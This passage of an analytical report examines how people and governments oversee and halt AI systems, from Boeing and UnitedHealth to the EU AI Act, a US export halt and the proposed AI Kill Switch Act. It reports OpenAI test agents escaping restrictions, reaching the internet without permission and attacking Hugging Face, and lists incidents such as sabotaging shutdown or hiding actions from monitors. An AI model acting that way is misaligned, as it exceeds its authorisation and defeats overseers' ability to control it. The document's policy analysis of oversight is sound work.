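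The objection also did not reach the people who made the final decision. They did not know about Thiokol's original written recommendation or its engineers' continuing opposition, and the Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. An overseer's objection should therefore go to the final decision-maker in her own words, even if her manager disagrees with it.

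### Boeing's inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough staff to review every new Boeing design fully. Stars and Stripes (2021) explains that the agency relies on Boeing employees to do much of the work on its behalf. These employees are supposed to be independent, but Boeing pays them and employs the managers whose work they may have to reject.

In November 2016, during the development of the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed its employees about undue pressure. According to a letter by the House committee chairmen DeFazio and Larsen, 39 per cent of respondents perceived such pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Business Insider reported, however, that more than 80 per cent were confident that they could address it. Respondents named workload and schedule as major causes, which fits the idea that an overseer's threshold for intervening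 can rise without anyone threatening her.

Two Boeing MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In Boeing's next survey, in 2019, 44 per cent of its safety engineers reported undue pressure. Boeing then began to reform its safety culture. AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary* describes a later survey in which 49 per cent said that interference had eased, 45 per cent saw no change and 6 per cent thought it had got worse.

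These surveys measured what employees felt, and do not show that pressure changed any particular decision about the MAX. The evidence about what Boeing told the FAA is more specific. Software called MCAS, which could automatically push the aircraft's nose down, played a part in both crashes. DeFazio and Larsen write that Boeing officials told the FAA at least twice that pilots' manuals did not need to mention MCAS, because it operated only far outside normal flight. On both fatal flights it activated within the normal range. An honest official who relied on Boeing's description could have approved the manuals without feeling any pressure.

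Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep pilot training short. It had been marketing the MAX as requiring no simulator training since 2014, years before the FAA decided what training pilots would need.

### A target for agreeing with the machine

An employer can also penalise overrides directly. A subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how many days an older patient would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the medical news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the estimate, then narrowed the target to 1 per cent that year. STAT also reported that employees who strayed from the target risked discipline or dismissal.

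One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If the target applies to an employee's average, every extra day for one patient has to be offset by shorter stays for others. An insurer may reasonably want its staff to treat similar patients alike, but the staff's job was to notice patients whose recovery the algorithm had misjudged.

UnitedHealth says that the tool only helps staff and families plan care, and that the company bases payment decisions on official coverage criteria. Patients' families have sued. They say that more than 90 per cent of appealed refusals were reversed, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. Those patients may have had unusually strong cases, so the 90 per cent is not the algorithm's error rate.

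The target also makes the records unreliable as evidence. If staff almost always agree with the estimate, it could be because the estimate is accurate or because they are afraid to depart from it. To find out which, an organisation would have to drop the target and have independent clinicians assess a sample of patients without seeing the estimate.

### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the system's reputation and the company behind it, just as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision.

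One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that a valve had received the command to close, and operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. The valve had stuck open, and the reactor lost cooling water. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, although others had designed the panel.

The fatal Uber test drive in Tempe is a less clear-cut case. In 2019 a prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She deserved some of the blame for not watching the road, but Uber had put few safeguards in place against such a lapse.

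Blaming overseers for misses raises m, which should in principle make them quicker to stop a system, but only if they have the information and time to do so. Blaming the person who clicked "approve" also makes a miss less damaging to the organisation. The organisation decides how many requests each overseer must handle and what her screen shows, and the blame gives it less reason to improve either.

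### OpenAI's board and Anthropic's pledge

OpenAI gave the board of a non-profit the power to stop its chief executive. The board's duty was to humanity, not to investors. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and anyone who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

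OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove Sam Altman but needed the staff to keep the company running. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, so they had a lot of money at stake.

A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development, so this was not a case of a company overruling a safety stop. The directors had given employees almost no explanation, so the staff had non-financial reasons to object. Helen Toner, a departing director, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Whoever was right, a board that found a real danger would have needed the same employees to carry out its order.

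In 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped this pledge in a new version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may be less safe. The threshold formula partly supports this, because it counts only the harm that a stop would still prevent. If a competitor would soon release an equally dangerous model, a lone pause might prevent little. Anthropic also promised to publish regular risk reports and plans for improving safety.

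But any company in a race can make the same argument, and each earns more if people accept it. A promise made beforehand is useful because it still applies when a pause has become expensive. Without one, an Anthropic employee who wants to halt a training run has to win an argument about competitors as well as about the model. This does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for capture, because the company gave a public-interest reason that could be correct.

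Companies do sometimes put an internal safety finding ahead of a commercial plan. On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. But OpenAI had just paused training after another agent escaped its restrictions, and a senator was demanding answers about the Hugging Face attack. Another failure would have done the company far more damage than usual, so the decision is weak evidence of what it would do under less scrutiny.

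### OpenAI's terms for outside investigators

After the Hugging Face attack, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, including one that OpenAI had asked for, and OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover. METR and Redwood both disclosed that the terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for preventing another attack. The investigators therefore had no mandate to ask why staff had let the test continue on 27 June.

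OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's public report. To protect its intellectual property, it also limited the report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report to the company had more than 100. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, apart from removals disclosed in the report.

OpenAI was also unusually open in some respects. It first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out the limits of that selection, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them a much fuller set of 1,196. Nine OpenAI researchers also answered their questions at some length.

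METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data. It also admits that, while drafting the report, its investigators knew harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting anyone in again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour makes them easier to trust. But even an unpaid investigator is not fully independent if she needs the company's permission for the next investigation.

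### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether changing such arrangements makes auditors more truthful. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. Auditors needed certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for filing inaccurate reports. But the plants chose the auditors and often paid them less than the measurements would have cost.

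Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial that covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the work.
- They sent an independent agency to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning.
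- In the second year, they linked auditors' pay to their accuracy.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system made such false reports 80 per cent less likely. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties if auditors reported accurately.

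Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues found that the same auditor reported more truthfully when the plant could not choose or pay her, so the new system had not just selected more honest people.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. It covered one industry in one state, and a second team could measure the pollution again a few weeks later. An AI model's willingness to deceive its developers is much harder to measure. The evidence is still unusually strong, because the researchers assigned the plants at random and checked the auditors' reports against independent readings.

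### Evaluators inside AI companies

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators on its premises. Altman promised the same for OpenAI, whose agreement with Apollo Research is an example of such embedded evaluation. The table compares the Gujarat systems with the terms of METR's investigation.

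| | Old system in Gujarat | New system in Gujarat | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chose the auditor** | The plant | A random draw | OpenAI, with METR's agreement |
| **Who paid** | The plant | A central pool | Nobody, apart from OpenAI's free credits |
| **Who checked the findings** | Almost nobody | An independent agency, for one reading in five | The published terms provide for no outside check |

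Embedding evaluators for four months should make them less dependent on information the company selects, because they can learn which records exist and ask for those it did not offer. But it also brings them closer to the staff they are assessing, and Kwak expects people in those conditions to adopt each other's views. As long as the company decides whom to invite, an evaluator who wants another invitation also has a reason to be lenient.

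The Gujarat results suggest that choosing reputable evaluators will not solve this. Rotating or certifying them may not be enough either, since the old system did both. In a closer copy of the trial, the laboratories would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would assign evaluators at random and pay them from it. A second team would repeat a random fifth of their tests without warning.

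This would be harder with AI than with chimneys. Few organisations have the skills to evaluate the most capable models, so there might be only four or five evaluators to draw from. Even a draw that small would prevent a laboratory from dismissing an evaluator whose findings it disliked. Repeating a test also requires the same version of the model. METR could not query the main model behind the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was a sensible way to contain the model, but a company could keep such a model available to approved investigators on an isolated computer.

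An accurate report must also reach somebody who can act on it. The plants in Gujarat presumably cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to read the reports and impose penalties. If an evaluator reports only to the company and the public, the company can accept some bad publicity and continue.

Whistleblower protection helps the company's own employees, who often know of a problem before any evaluator does. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it and told them they could lose their vested shares if they refused. OpenAI dropped the terms, and Altman said the company had never taken anyone's shares back, but the threat alone gave employees a strong reason to keep quiet.

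In the threshold formula, protection reduces f. If a false alarm and a miss would harm an employee equally, and protection removes 90 per cent of the harm from a false alarm, her threshold falls from 50 to about 9 per cent. That is a large improvement, but still well above the 1 per cent that the public interest may require. Some of the remaining harm is social, such as coldness from colleagues, which no law can prevent. The trial in Gujarat did not test whistleblowing, but its repeat measurements suggest that it would also help if somebody outside the company could quickly check what an employee reports. She would then not have to prove the danger by herself before speaking up.

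## What does the law require, and who else may order a halt?

The auditors in Gujarat reported to a regulator that could punish a plant. An overseer at an AI company may need similar backing when her employer doesn't want to halt a system. The law can require companies to give her certain powers, and it can let an official outside the company order a halt when nobody inside will.

### What Article 14 gives an overseer

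The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assesses borrowers or identifies people by their faces at a distance. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that built the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as amended in July 2026, lists five abilities that the overseer must have "as appropriate and proportionate". For a recruiter whose software ranks applicants, they might look like this:

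1. **Understand and monitor the system.** She knows that the software has seen few foreign diplomas, and she notices when it puts every nurse who trained abroad near the bottom.
2. **Stay aware of automation bias.** She knows that a high score may sway her even when the application is weak.
3. **Interpret the output.** She can tell whether a score of 92 means a good match with the job or just a better match than 92 per cent of the other applicants.
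4. **Override it.** She can ignore the ranking and invite the applicant in last place, or decide not to use the software at all for an unusual job.
5. **Stop it in a safe state.** She can halt the software before it sends out rejections, and the applications wait for a person.

The recruiter's employer also has duties as the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. It also requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think that normal use endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

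For remote biometric identification, the law also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But both will probably look at the same two photographs, so their errors will overlap. EU or national law can also waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

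The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them shortly before. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation.

Even then, the rules will not cover most coding agents or an agent that pays invoices, because neither use is on the high-risk list. A company that gives such an agent access to its bank account can decide for itself whether to include a stop button.

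### What Article 14 leaves open

Article 14 sets no maximum miss rate, so a recruiter who overlooks nine bad rankings out of ten can still have all five abilities on paper. It also sets no time limit for a stop, so one that takes an hour might comply even if the software can reject every applicant in a minute. Nor does it protect the overseer from pressure by her employer. A target for agreeing with the machine, like the one STAT reported at UnitedHealth, would arguably deprive her of the authority that Article 26 requires, but neither article forbids such a target.

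Article 14 covers everything from exam grading to border control, so a single maximum miss rate would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others. The law sets no numbers and instead requires oversight "commensurate with the risks". A regulator could still require each company to measure and justify its own miss rate and stopping time.

Without numerical requirements, inspectors will struggle to tell whether a company complies. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts effective oversight with requirements such as documentation and accuracy, for which regulators can set thresholds or use checklists. An inspector can confirm that there is a stop button and that the overseer attended a course, but neither shows that the overseer would notice a failure and press the button in time. Planted test cases and shutdown drills would be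 better evidence.

Technical standards could supply some of the missing detail. European standards bodies have been drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight. The Commission proposed the postponement partly because the standards for high-risk systems were late.

The legal scholar Melanie Fink examines Article 14 in a book chapter published in May. Universiteit Leiden (2026) reports that she groups its requirements under the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. Fink warns against assuming that adding a person automatically makes decisions safer or fairer. The European Data Protection Supervisor reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 report, based on cases such as the Polish job centres. That report is guidance, so a company does not break the AI Act merely by ignoring it.

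The Act seems weakest on the reviewer's working environment. Most of Article 14 concerns the product, but the employer decides whether a reviewer has one minute or ten seconds for each case. A regulator or court could close part of the gap by reading "necessary support" to include enough time.

### The Commission's power to recall a model

The AI Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, separately from high-risk systems. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

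*Article 93* of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission the power to stop a model. The Commission "may request" that a provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as keeping a system from reaching new customers, and recall as taking it back from existing customers or disabling it. A provider that doesn't comply with the Commission's request risks a fine.

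The Commission can act under Article 93 without waiting for a particular incident, as long as its request is "necessary and appropriate". The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This procedure is better suited to a dispute that lasts weeks than to an attack already under way.

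There is no public sign that the Commission has used this power. When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission's first known formal step came in late August, when its AI Office sent companies requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the requests to 24 August, while *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives 29 August. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release.

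The Next Web pointed out in September that outsiders can't know whether the Commission has used its shutdown power, because the AI Office publishes nothing about it. A private request to delay a launch could stay secret, though a recall of a popular model would be hard to hide because customers would lose access to it.

The power may also not cover a model that a company uses only internally. OpenAI says the model driving the attack on Hugging Face was never on the market. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may still cover unreleased models. Even if she is right, withdrawal and recall make little sense for a product that nobody has bought. The Commission could ask for other safety measures, but only after an evaluation had raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk at European level.

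### An American halt by export order

The United States has no equivalent of Article 93, but its government halted two AI models in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order that reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The order used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from the company's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

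Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the government's concern. The company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon found it. Anthropic says the technique exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but the letter gave it no specific claim to answer.

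The government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, says Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and report malicious activity.

A government can therefore quickly halt a model that runs on its developer's computers, even without a law written for the purpose. But the order, which concerned foreign nationals, also cut off American customers, presumably because Anthropic had no quick way to tell them apart. The company could not easily have foreseen the order. Ten days earlier, a presidential order had proposed voluntary government testing of advanced models and, as MeriTalk reports, had explicitly not authorised mandatory licensing.

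Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe AI releases, but through a legal process that is transparent and based on technical facts.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in the US House of Representatives would create a process of this kind. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A new laboratory with a powerful model but few customers would therefore not be covered unless the Department of Homeland Security changed the definition, which it would have to review every year.

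Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the model down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. Such an incident occurs if a model

- sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
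- does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal its developer did not intend or removing its own safety restrictions.

Following such an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order the company to act after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate. The bill also tells the department to consider rules with graded measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, suspending the model or moving its users to an earlier version. Officials could not halt the model themselves; Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order.

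The company would then confirm to the department that it had complied, and the department would have to verify this, for instance by inspecting the site. Such verification would have been useful in July, when OpenAI overlooked for six days a saved version of the models behind the attack.

A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for orders and doesn't specify who may lift one or what the company must show first.

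Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day. A company that earns $500 million a year from its model takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it would obey. One that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay while it contested the order. But the government could also take the company to court, and few companies would want to be seen defying an emergency order.

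The bill might not have applied to the attack that prompted it, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means simulating attacks in a controlled environment to find a system's weaknesses, and the test was arguably no longer controlled once its agents had broken into another company. But it could still count as "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, whereas OpenAI had not released the model.

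On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill does not pass by then, somebody will have to introduce it again in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary act earlier. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill and that Obernolte has not yet accepted her changes.

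| | Who orders the halt | When | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Article 93** (in force) | European Commission | When "necessary and appropriate" | Unclear |
| **Export order** (June 2026) | US government | National security | Barred foreign employees |
| **AI Kill Switch Act** (bill) | Secretary of homeland security | After a covered incident | Probably not covered |
| **FRONTIER Act** (bill, as introduced) | Secretary of commerce | Before harm, if catastrophe is imminent | Covered |

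### Shutdown and audit rules in the states

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training any model that would cost more than $100 million and exceed a set amount of computation. The shutdown had to cover training as well as every copy under the developer's control, so the rule would have applied to unreleased models. The bill did not empower any official to order an emergency shutdown. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

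Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405 rely on audits instead. SB 315 concerns outside audits of companies that develop the most powerful models. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would make AI auditors register with the state and let people report misconduct by auditors. A shutdown requirement is worth little unless somebody checks that the shutdown works, and an auditor could do so by halting a model in a drill, timing the halt and looking for copies that were still running. But an auditor who finds that the shutdown fails cannot stop the model herself, and if the company chooses and pays her, she may hesitate to report the failure.

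Congress may override state laws of this kind. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Trahan's new version would override only state rules weaker than the federal ones.

### Should a government be able to halt a model?

Supporters of the Kill Switch Act point out that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut their systems down. In a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares the bill to the brakes that let cars go fast. A better argument is that a government official does not lose her bonus or her colleagues' goodwill when she stops a company's model. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also wants the government to be able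 to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

The race between companies was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause. A government could also help with that race by making every company stop at once. But H.R. 9917 would not do this, because an order under the bill would apply only to the company that had the incident.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who thinks a government is very unlikely to act in time. He is right about fast attacks. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, a week before OpenAI linked it to its own agents, and no official can order a halt over something the company has not noticed. A government halt makes more sense for a danger that lasts for weeks. OpenAI's agents had first reached the internet without permission in May, but an official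 could have acted on that only if the company had reported it. A 15-day reporting deadline would be too slow for many such cases, and H.R. 9917 would not require a report until something counted as a covered incident.

Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and stop competing to do better. That could happen, particularly if companies only have to show that a switch exists. It is less likely if they have to prove in regular drills how fast the switch works, because customers could then compare companies.

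Officials may lack the knowledge to use the power well. Orders under H.R. 9917 would go through the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. In November Congressman Josh Gottheimer said the budget debate should examine whether CISA has enough staff, and ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a proposed pilot to recruit AI specialists to the agency. Officials also need evidence, and two members of the House who asked OpenAI about the July attack did not get the logs. The bill would help by letting the department demand documents and testimony.

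Political misuse is a more serious worry, because the June order took two products away from customers around the world without a public explanation. Sam Altman objected to the wider pattern, in which officials also decided which companies could use a new model. He said he disliked "the government picking the customers". The safeguards in H.R. 9917 are weak, since the first appeal goes to the official who gave the order and no reply counts as a refusal. A better law would still let the secretary respond to an emergency at once, but the order would lapse after, say, 72 hours unless she published her reasons and a judge agreed to extend it.

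A halt also hurts people who depend on the model, a concern that TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises for businesses. Suppose a three-day shutdown would cost a model's users $300 million, and the disaster it might prevent would cost $10 billion. By the threshold rule, officials should order the shutdown once the chance of disaster passes about 3 per cent. If disabling only the model's hacking abilities would prevent the same disaster at a cost of $10 million, the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent. Officials can order this narrower step only if the company has already built the control for it. Anthropic apparently had no narrower control for foreign nationals in June.

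A halt order can't recall a model whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are already public. Anyone who has downloaded them can run a copy that the developer can't switch off. H.R. 9917 directs the department to consider how companies release their weights when it decides whom to cover, but it provides no way to stop the copies. The government would have to intervene before such models are released.

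Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence service, access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to test each model, which could be extended by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. But if the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. If the agency were understaffed, some models would be released unreviewed, and nobody could recall those whose weights were public.
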